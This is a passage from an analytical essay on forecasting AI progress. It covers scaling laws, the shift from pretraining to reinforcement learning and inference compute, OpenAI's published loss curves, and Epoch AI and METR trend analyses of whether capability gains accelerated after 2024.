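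Forecasts also work better for narrower questions, such as which of several collections of text will produce the best model. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes earlier work in which tiny models predicted the ranking of 25 such collections for a model with a billion parameters, using 0.01% of the larger model's compute. This ranking is enough for a developer choosing what to train on, but a safety planner can't use it to predict when a model will cross a capability threshold.

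### Stable ceilings, except in mathematics

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how high the best models can score with a given amount of pretraining compute, rather than predicting one model's score. They combined about 5,000 existing sets of results with more than 2,000 new ones, nearly all for models that anyone can download. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of models should fall below. They then checked whether models released in the following months stayed below it.

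The share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98% on four benchmarks, which cover general reasoning, graduate-level science, broad knowledge and puzzles in story form. The ceiling was less stable for following instructions, and it moved most on MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems.

| Estimated ceiling for a model with 13 billion parameters | Earliest models | Latest models |
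|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 15% | 52% |

The increase on MMLU-Pro, which looks large for a supposedly stable benchmark, is between models with the same number of parameters, not the same compute. A newer model of the same size may have trained on far more text. The highest score achievable at a given size can therefore rise even if the highest score achievable with a given amount of compute stays the same.

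Mathematics is different because much of the ability comes from training after pretraining. Models fresh from pretraining were already close to the ceiling on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5, where later training made up the difference. As developers improved that training, math scores rose even with the same pretraining compute. These gains were mainly in models with a lot of pretraining compute, which suggests that the newer methods work best on strong base models.

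Leaked test questions could also raise scores. Zhang and colleagues found no clear sign that newer models did suspiciously well on a 2025 mathematics competition compared with an older test. However, this comparison could not rule out leaks from the older test, because its questions were public before any of the models came out.

The tests of stability were fairly easy to pass. Each covered only the next few months and amounts of compute that earlier models had already used, so they don't show whether the curves extend to larger models. Accounting for compute also improved the forecasts less than one might expect. A constant ceiling that ignored compute missed the intended 98% by 3.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. In a harder test on about 2,400 other models, released up to March 2026, the old ceilings still held for most tasks, and the main exceptions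 were again in mathematics.

Slower growth in pretraining compute would therefore harm forecasts less than forecasters might fear. The same curves should still apply to knowledge tests, but would predict slower gains. In mathematics, pretraining compute had already become a poor predictor of the best scores. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new training method could raise any of the ceilings, and their approach would detect this only after models had begun to exceed the old ceiling.

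Researchers still disagree about how unpredictable sudden gains are. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that nobody can reliably predict when specific capabilities will appear, and that it is too early to know whether new forecasting methods will help. For example, they note that models became much better at adding large numbers when prompted to work step by step. A forecast from training compute would have missed this gain, because it came from a new way of using the models. They also warn that benchmark scores are an uncertain guide to practical ability. A model that gets 90% on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build a working application, so even a perfect forecast of the score would leave much of the risk unknown.

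## Has AI left the pretraining regime, and do the newer methods follow laws of their own?

Developers never gave up pretraining, though it improved slowly for a few years. From late 2024 they got much of their progress from reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training that rewards a model for good outputs, often ones a computer can check. They also let models use more inference compute, the computation used to answer a question. Reasoning models rely on both, because RL teaches them to work through a problem at length before answering, which takes more inference compute. In 2026 pretraining began to improve quickly again, and the newer methods now add to its gains. Researchers can predict some of the gains from RL, but so far only over a much shorter range than the pretraining laws cover.

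### Signs that returns were falling

In autumn 2024, headlines declared that scaling was dead. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, AI companies were reportedly finding that the gains from larger pretraining runs no longer justified multiplying their size. GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, seemed to confirm this. According to Fortune's *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that it "won't crush benchmarks", and the company wrote that it was "not a frontier model". Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic.

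GPT-5 followed that summer. Each earlier GPT model had used about a hundred times the compute of the one before, a trend that would have put GPT-5 at about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Transformer cites an estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

The supply of text is another constraint. At the 20 tokens per parameter discussed earlier, the text a developer needs grows with the square root of compute. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens, and a run of 10<sup>28</sup> needs about 180 trillion. A developer who runs out of good text has to repeat it, and with the usual methods a large model then starts to memorize the repeated text and gets worse at predicting other text.

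Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, report a way around this. They train much larger models on repeated text, discourage memorizing with a stronger penalty on large parameter values, and average the predictions of several models. Loss then keeps falling with compute even though the text stays the same. Their recommendations for a run of 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP are a long extrapolation, since they report checking their training settings only up to 16 times the compute used in their fits.

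Better data also helps. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of yearly data sets and yearly training methods from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better models cut it 3.7-fold. The runs were tiny, at most 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, but the result suggests that even pretraining never depended on compute alone.

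In October 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord made the most detailed argument that progress had moved away from pretraining, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. Ord compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the older model it probably started from. For each of three benchmarks, Ord drew a line relating the reasoning model's score to the length of its answers, then measured how far the older model fell below that line to find the gain from reinforcement learning at equal length. The rest of the improvement came from longer answers, which were up to 30 times as long on MATH Level 5.

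| Benchmark | Gain from RL at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition math) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Two Epoch AI researchers had earlier tested the reasoning model with its thinking turned off and attributed about half of its improvement to training and half to longer output. Ord points out that even with thinking off, the model wrote about twice as much as the older one, so their estimate for training included some benefit from length.

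These shares come from one pair of models, and Ord had to guess which model Sonnet 3.7 started from. They also include, under inference, gains that needed RL first. A model without the RL training would probably have made poor use of 30 times as many tokens, so the contributions of RL and inference are hard to separate.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises a different objection. It counts a gain as inference scaling only if the model's cost rises relative to what a person would cost for the same task. If a model spends $1 on a job that would cost $100 for a person to do, and its successor spends $10 on a $1,000 job, the successor spends ten times as much because the job is bigger, but still only 1% of the human cost. This is a good reason to doubt that progress on long tasks depends on unaffordable answers. It applies less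 to Ord's table, where the questions stayed the same and only the answers got longer.

### The case that developers were waiting

A disappointing product is poor evidence that a scaling law has failed. Under the formula in the last section, a tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor. A company might find that improvement too small to justify its price, or lack the chips to achieve it, even if the scaling law still holds.

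The chip shortage was real. Transformer reports You's estimate that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would have occupied around half of them for three months. By another estimate, 44% of OpenAI's compute went to answering users' questions, so a run on that scale would have left almost nothing for experiments.

RL also offered large gains for the money at the time, because developers had spent so little on it. Bob McGrew, a former chief research officer of OpenAI, wrote that pretraining "isn't dead, it's just waiting for reasoning to catch up". On this view, companies were putting money where it bought the most improvement, as Christiano's argument about shifting investment predicts.

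Larger models take more computation to train and to produce each token. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* argues that most models of 2025 were smaller than the best size even for the compute available in 2024, and that Nvidia's newer systems would make larger ones easy to serve in 2026. It also offers another explanation for GPT-4.5's reception, namely that the model looked weak beside smaller ones because, unlike them, it had not received the full benefit of RL.

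Both explanations imply that pretraining would resume once new data centers opened. In 2025, Epoch AI's researchers expected this to happen, predicting that GPT-6 would use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch's Josh You did not expect a new run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP before 2027.

### Pretraining in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of its models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), giving outsiders their first good look inside a leading company. Pachocki calls this measure log-perplexity. The last column below converts it to the typical probability of the right token, as in the previous section. The figures come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

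| Point on OpenAI's curve | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR, with a sharp bend in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and by about 0.156 a year after it, which is about seven times as fast.

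The details support both sides of the dispute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss. OpenAI's progress in those years therefore came almost entirely from later training and reasoning, as Ord had argued. But GPT-4.5 had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, a model from after the bend. Customers did not yet find GPT-4.5 very useful, and its release persuaded many people that pretraining had run out, but it was more than a year ahead of OpenAI's other models on loss, which pretraining is supposed to reduce.

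The chart calls for caution, partly because OpenAI measured loss on a small sample of its own code. Ord has suggested that recent models may do better because they train on more code. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are 10% longer on average, a model equally good at predicting text will have a 10% higher loss, which would make the flat years look flatter than they were. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the chart as proof that pretraining was merely boring, but would like to see it drawn against training compute. That would show whether OpenAI improved its models by using more compute or by discovering something new.

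It probably did both. Pachocki wrote that a "similar avalanche" of fundamental pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which suggests that much of the progress in 2026 came from new ideas. If so, pretraining has been advancing in bursts, and a forecaster who expected smooth improvement from pretraining and jumps from the newer methods would have had it backwards.

In December, Kaplan (2026) responded to OpenAI in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, uses loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. This measure excludes any gains from RL.

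In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the combined contribution of everything outside pretraining, including RL, from 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal pretraining loss, scores on Epoch AI's combined index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress came from outside pretraining, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text instead of code. This weakens Ord's objection to OpenAI's chart but does not refute it, because Ivanov tested different models. The split may also be different for closed models at the frontier.

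Much less is public about the size of the 2026 runs. In July 2026 the largest run known to Epoch AI was still xAI's Grok 4, released a year earlier, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. At the usual fivefold annual growth, the largest run by then would have been about 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The biggest 2026 models may have used 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, but this is an informal guess, because their developers have not disclosed the figures. Claude Mythos reportedly costs about five times as much to use as earlier models, which is indirect evidence that it is several times as large.

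Totals like these are also becoming a worse measure of pretraining compute. A chart from Grok 4's launch suggested that xAI had used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. If the estimate for Grok 4 covers both stages, pretraining would have taken only about half of it, or 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

### How RL and inference compute raise performance

In RL on checkable problems, the model tries each problem several times, and a program marks each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Training then makes attempts that score above the problem's average more likely and those below it less likely. With four right answers out of 16, the average is 0.25, so each right answer counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all 16 are wrong, every attempt is average and the model learns nothing from them.

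RL therefore needs problems that the model already solves occasionally. When a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, 98% of groups of 16 attempts contain no right answer, compared with 44% when it succeeds once in 20. A modest improvement in pretraining could make a whole class of problems usable for RL at about the same time, which is one way a smooth fall in loss might lead to a sudden gain in ability.

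RL also uses compute inefficiently. In pretraining, the model gets a correction for every token, but in RL it may write thousands of tokens and receive a single score. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

Inference compute helps because a model that writes more can check its steps and abandon a bad approach. The returns are roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase adds a similar number of points until the score nears its maximum. In OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, the score on the AIME math competition rises from about 20% to 80% with a hundred times the inference compute.

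Simply having a model try a problem repeatedly can produce a similar curve. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and a checker can recognize the right answer, ten attempts will include at least one success 40% of the time, and a hundred attempts 99% of the time. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* cautions that it is hard to tell o1's reasoning from such brute force on a chart with a logarithmic compute scale, though its author guesses that o1 does better.

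### Can early RL training predict the rest?

Meta and several universities carried out the first large study of this question. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on math problems. They held back 1,000 problems, tested the model on them every 100 training steps with 16 attempts each, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

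$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_C$ is the share of attempts that succeed after compute $C$, and $R_0$ is the share before RL. $A$ is the ceiling that the method approaches with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

The forecasts worked well. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours matched the results up to 45,000. Three repeats of a shorter run gave ceilings within about two percentage points of each other. For comparison, DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on an older type of chip for the RL training of R1-Zero, an early reasoning model.

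But these forecasts extended the data by a factor of two or three, and OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss from models with as little as a ten-thousandth of its compute. They also continued a run already under way, whereas OpenAI's concerned a model it had barely begun to train. Extending an RL curve much further is hard for a mathematical reason. When $C$ is far below $C_{\text{mid}}$, the formula is approximately

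$$R_C \approx R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{C_{\text{mid}}^B}\,C^B,$$

so the early data reveal only the ratio of the ceiling's height to the distance. A high ceiling far away looks the same as a low one nearby. The table compares two invented methods that both start at 20%, with $B = 2$.

| GPU-hours | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling 60%, halfway at 5,000 hours | 21.5% | 28% | 40% | 52% | 59% |
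| Ceiling 100%, halfway at 7,071 hours | 21.6% | 29% | 47% | 73% | 98% |

Nobody could tell these methods apart after 1,000 hours, and even after 2,500 hours the difference was within ordinary noise. A forecaster has to wait until the curve starts to bend, by which time the model has made much of its gain.

Khatri and colleagues also found that different methods have different ceilings. Larger batches of problems and longer answers raised the ceiling but slowed early progress, so the better choice often looked worse at first. A bigger pretrained model helped most, overtaking the 8-billion-parameter model's results with a sixth of the RL compute. Many other choices, such as how to average the marks, mainly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling.

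One of the largest improvements was a numerical fix. The software that generates answers and the software that trains on them calculate probabilities slightly differently. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer reduced the mismatch and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Before the fix, even a perfectly fitted curve would have put the method's limit at 52%. The curve describes one method with one model and one set of problems, so it can't be used to predict a discovery that changes the method. On the small model, the fix made little difference when combined with the researchers' other improvements, which suggests that some of these discoveries overlap.

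The held-back problems came from the same collection as the training problems, which makes this an easy test of prediction. The best method also improved steadily on AIME. But with small batches, the model stopped improving on outside benchmarks while its score on the held-back problems kept rising, so a developer could see steady progress on that score without learning whether the model was becoming more useful. Training on math and code together produced predictable curves for both. The researchers left for later work long tasks with many actions, which attract much of the commercial and safety interest.

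*IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) studies how best to scale the compute RL uses to generate attempts. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since been updated, says the S-shaped curve distinguishes a higher ceiling from a faster approach to it, which researchers often confuse. So RL now has laws of a sort, although outsiders can't check them against the frontier companies' own runs.

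### What RL is worth in pretraining compute

Ord also tried to work out how much RL would replace a given amount of pretraining. On OpenAI's charts for o1, a hundred times the RL compute raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%. The slope is half that for inference compute, so Ord concluded that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. A tenfold increase in RL is then worth about a threefold increase in inference. Earlier estimates had put a hundredfold increase in training compute, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, on a par with a thousandfold increase in inference. Doubling the number of tenfold increases from three to six gives

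$$100\times\text{ pretraining}\;\approx\;1{,}000\times\text{ inference}\;\approx\;1{,}000{,}000\times\text{ RL}.$$

This is less hopeless than it sounds because RL started with very little compute. The table shows how much compute each tenfold increase requires, assuming, as Ord did, that the first reasoning models used 1% as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

| RL compute, relative to pretraining | Total training compute | Increase over the row above |
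|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

Early increases in RL compute added little to total training compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase in RL raises the total 5.5-fold, and the one after that raises it 9.2-fold. Ord expected the gains that needed little extra compute to end soon after GPT-5, leaving inference as the main way to turn compute into ability, and took this as a reason to expect slower progress.

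The arithmetic in the table is sound, but the exchange rate is fragile. Ord had to read it from charts of results on one math competition, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis. The rate also assumes that the method stays the same. The numerical fix shows that a better method can achieve what the old one could not with any amount of extra compute, and the result for the larger model shows that how much RL achieves depends on pretraining. If better pretraining makes each hour of RL more valuable, no single rate can convert one into the other.

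Developers can also use inference compute to improve training. They can let a model reason at length, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the next model to produce them more directly. Users would then pay for less of the long reasoning. Nobody outside the companies knows how much this helps, because finding out would require comparing several generations of models at equal budgets.

Ord was right that RL could not keep growing so cheaply, but he expected too little from pretraining, which sped up within months of his forecast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and concluded with confidence that faster growth in training compute did not explain the company's recent acceleration. METR tentatively estimated that most of the acceleration came from AI's help. A forecast based on exchange rates between kinds of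 compute would not account for that help.

### How close is the parallel with Dennard scaling?

The comparison between pretraining and Dennard scaling fails in one respect, at least so far. Dennard scaling ended because of leakage current, which depends on temperature and which no amount of spending could remove. The slowdown in pretraining looks much more like a choice, made because developers were short of chips, large models were too expensive to serve, and RL was cheaper. Pretraining improved again when those conditions changed, whereas clock speeds never returned to their old rate of growth.

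Economic limits can still be firm, and some are approaching. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI thinks they could stop contributing around 2027. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year. At that rate, spending of $40 billion a year would grow to more than $2.5 trillion a year in three years. As with the rising power of processors, the trend may look smooth until it reaches the limit.

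Pipelining in processors is a closer parallel. It raised clock speeds faster than transistors improved, until the pipeline stages became too short. Raising RL compute from 1% of pretraining compute to an equal amount similarly added a one-time gain to the underlying trend, and the gain looked smooth while it lasted.

The two cases are also alike in which tasks benefit. A faster clock sped up all software, and pretraining improved nearly everything a language model does, if unevenly. Specialized chips and RL both favor particular tasks. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) cites one study in which RL on math improved other kinds of reasoning more than training on worked examples did, and another in which the benefits spread unevenly and rarer tasks needed their own training data. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model only five attempts to submit working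 code and no outside tools. Epoch's researchers suggest developers have not aimed their RL at such conditions. This is only one benchmark. The return of pretraining should also spread gains more widely again, so the gap between checkable tasks and the rest may stop growing.

More cores were initially chipmakers' one main replacement for faster clocks, and their value depended on how well programmers could divide the work. AI developers have been using RL, longer reasoning, better data and renewed pretraining all at once. If these methods advanced independently, their good and bad years would partly cancel out, as in the earlier example of ten firms. But they reinforce each other. A stronger pretrained model gains more from RL, and RL makes long reasoning worth the compute. An advance in pretraining can therefore make all the other methods more effective at the same time, which produces larger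 steps than independent methods would.

Combining several methods also makes progress harder to track. Epoch AI notes that heavier RL, more inference compute and visible reasoning arrived within the same few months, so public data can't easily separate their effects. OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling faster around February 2026, but the public didn't see the curve until November, whereas anyone could see clock speed level off in 2004 because it was printed in every processor's specifications.

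## Since 2024, has AI progress jumped more and been harder to forecast?

Outsiders rarely see a company's loss curve, so they mostly judge the pace of AI from public test scores. On the broadest scale, the top score jumped in September 2024, when the first reasoning models arrived. It then rose more than twice as fast as before and, for almost two years, stayed closer to its trend. The models of autumn 2026 have put that regularity in doubt. Forecasters have made some large errors, most often by underestimating progress.

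### How the two scales work

A single benchmark can't compare models that are far apart, because the weak ones score near zero and the strong ones near 100%. Epoch AI's combined index, the ECI, gets around this by linking benchmarks through the models that took more than one of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the formula for a model's score:

$$\text{score}=\sigma\big(\alpha(C-D)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

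where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and an $\alpha$ of 0.1, models at 130, 140, 150, 160 and 170 will score 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%.

Suppose a second benchmark has the same $\alpha$, and the model at 130 scores 88% on it. Its difficulty is then 110, which makes it 40 points easier than the first. This comparison works even if no model scores close to 50% on both benchmarks. The researchers used a computer to find the values that best reproduce all the scores at once. Their original data had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

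The formula determines only the differences between scores, so Epoch AI chose the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation uses no release dates or compute figures, so it doesn't force the top score to rise in a straight line over time. But the benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and a single score hides differences in what models are good at. For example, Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that uses images.

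METR's time horizon uses the same S-shaped curve, with human working time as the measure of difficulty. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. METR times people on three sets of tasks, runs each model about eight times on each task, and fits a curve of the form

$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\left(\beta\log_2\frac{h}{t}\right),$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's horizon and $\beta$ sets the steepness. When $t=h$, the model succeeds half the time. With a horizon of two hours and a $\beta$ of 0.6, a model completes 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. It reaches 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes, so people who want reliable work will find a two-hour horizon much less impressive than it sounds.

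The horizon also depends on statistical choices. After correcting a fitting error, METR (2026) reviewed the assumptions behind its results and found that most reasonable alternatives would lower the recent 50% horizons, and many would also raise the 80% horizons.

The two scales agree fairly well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that capability explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. By its formula, GPT-5's 20-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet corresponds to a horizon about 22 times as long. Linear growth on the ECI therefore corresponds roughly to a horizon that doubles at a steady rate.

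### A test for acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, a metric it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. It fitted eight curves to each metric.

| Curve | What happens to the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Single line | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | Has one constant value for reasoning models and another for the rest |
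| Bent line | Changes once, if the data justify it |
| Log-augmented line | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | Becomes infinite at some future date |

A flexible curve can fit old data well and still forecast badly, so the researchers tested each curve on data it had not seen. They fitted it to the early models, predicted all the later ones, then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process. Their main measure was the typical error over the next six months. They also prepared the data in four ways, such as using only record-breaking models or all the main releases from three companies, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

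Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts on the ECI, the horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started above the older trend and then improved two to three times as fast. A single line forecast best on WeirdML V2, but that result is weaker because the benchmark had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

Several of the other accelerating curves did nearly as well as the split, so the study can't show whether progress switched to a faster constant rate or keeps speeding up. The difference is small over six months but larger over four years. If the ECI is rising by 14 points a year, it will gain 7.0 points in six months at a constant rate, and 7.4 if the rate grows by three points every year. Over four years, it will gain 56 points at the constant rate and 80 at the growing one.

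The split also relies on hindsight. A forecaster in mid-2024 would not have known that a new kind of model was coming soon, or where its line would start. The test is good evidence that the rate changed, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the change. Epoch AI adds that the three metrics that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and have concentrated their training.

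In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the ECI result and reported that the top score among reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year among other models.

The date of the break is less certain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that progress on the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released a reasoning model, and that progress on METR's horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. The April date could be an artefact of fitting a bent line without a jump, because such a line has to steepen early to reach the scores of the first reasoning models. But better training may also have sped up progress before those models came out.

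### The jump of September 2024

Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record at 130.0 from 20 June 2024. On 12 September, OpenAI released o1-mini, which scored 136.6. At the old rate of 6.4 points a year, that 6.6-point gain equals about 12 and a half months of progress. Slightly less than three months had passed, so the jump was almost ten months by AI Impacts' method.

Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1-mini runs from 133.0 to 138.0, so the jump could equal three to twelve months of progress at the earlier rate. The choice of earlier rate affects this estimate even more.

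| Source of the earlier rate | Points a year | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| All record-setting non-reasoning models, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6.4 | 10 months |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, March 2023 to June 2024 | 3.0 | 24 months |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, February to June 2024 | 11.4 | 4 months |

The rates differ so much because progress before the break was very uneven, even though people remember those years as the calmest of pretraining. GPT-4 kept the record for 11 and a half months, a run that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) featured in its July edition. Claude 3 Opus then beat it by only 0.3 points, and the record rose another 3.5 points over the next four months.

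Someone watching the index would have needed more than one model to recognise the break. Epoch AI gives a range in which the next record-setting model should fall 90% of the time. Around the release of o1-mini, the range for non-reasoning models ran from about 127 to 138, and o1-mini was unusually good but still inside it. The full o1 model scored 142.7 in December, above the range's upper limit of 139. Recognising the break would have been harder than this suggests, because Epoch AI calculated the range later, using models that did not exist at the time.

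### Progress around the new line

If models are more widely scattered around the new trend than they were around the old one, measured in months of progress, that would suggest that AI progress now depends on a few large inventions. The table compares each record-setting reasoning model with Epoch AI's fitted line.

| Model | Release | ECI | Line | Months ahead (+) or behind (−) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
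| o1-mini | Sep 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 | −0.6 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 | +1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | 144.6 | 145.1 | −0.4 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 147.1 | 145.7 | +1.2 |
| o3-pro | Jun 2025 | 147.5 | 147.8 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Oct 2025 | 150.3 | 152.4 | −1.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 153.1 | 154.1 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 | +0.1 |
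| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 2026 | 156.2 | 157.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Mar 2026 | 158.6 | 158.2 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.4 |

Every model was less than two months from the trend line. The typical distance was 1.2 points, or one month of progress. For the earlier trend line, it was 2.0 points, or almost four months at the slower rate of progress then. The largest jump between consecutive records, from o1-mini to o1, equaled two months of progress. Much of this scatter could be measurement error, since the 90% interval for a single score is often four to six points wide.

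The comparison isn't entirely fair to the earlier period, because older models' scores are less certain, which adds to the scatter around their trend line. Including only record-setting models also makes both trends look smoother, because it leaves out disappointing releases.

Forecasting partway through is a harder test than fitting a line afterwards. A straight line fitted in June 2025 to the first five models in the table would have risen by 14.4 points a year. Its predictions for the next eight record-setters would have been off by 1.3 points on average (root mean square), or about a month of progress. Its prediction for Claude Fable 5, a year ahead, would have been off by 0.1 points, which is partly luck.

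The same exercise fails for the older models. A line through the first five non-reasoning record-setters, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rises by only 2.3 points a year. It would have predicted too low a score for each of the next five, which all came within about eight months. The average error would have been 5.5 points, or ten months of progress at the rate Epoch AI later measured for non-reasoning models.

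Both exercises use Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates of the scores, so a forecaster at the time would have worked with slightly different numbers. They still suggest that the top score became easier to predict after the break, and the processor data had suggested that faster progress could have this effect. In mid-2024, Epoch AI's 90% range for the next non-reasoning model to set a record covered 20 months of progress, and a year later the range for reasoning models covered five months.

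### Claude Mythos Preview

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR could give only a lower bound because its task set had too few tasks long enough to test the model properly.

This may not have been a jump. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, had a horizon of about 12 hours. If horizons double every four months, the leading model should have reached 17 hours by the time of the announcement. But the range of 8.5 to 55 hours covers 2.7 doublings, or almost 11 months of progress at that pace, so Mythos Preview could have been well ahead of the trend or behind it.

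On the ECI, Mythos Preview appears to have been close to trend. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists its score on Anthropic's own version of the index as 159.2, and Epoch AI's trend line stood at about 159.6 that week. The two versions use different data, so this comparison could easily miss a gap of a few points between the model and the trend.

The model looked like a much larger break on Anthropic's internal chart, perhaps partly because the company had been behind. On Epoch AI's index, Opus 4.6 was about two points below the line for record-setting models. A company that catches up with the industry in one release shows a jump on its own chart but barely moves the industry's. The company's chart is more useful for deciding how urgently to test Anthropic's next model, and the industry's is more useful for estimating when any developer will reach a given capability.

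Mythos Preview was thus near trend on general capability and, by the estimate described earlier, about seven months ahead on cyber benchmarks. Its position on task length could not be determined precisely. The cyber lead was also short. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out 16 days later, and Epoch AI notes that skeptics pointed to a range of cyber benchmarks on which the two models were level.

### The records of autumn 2026

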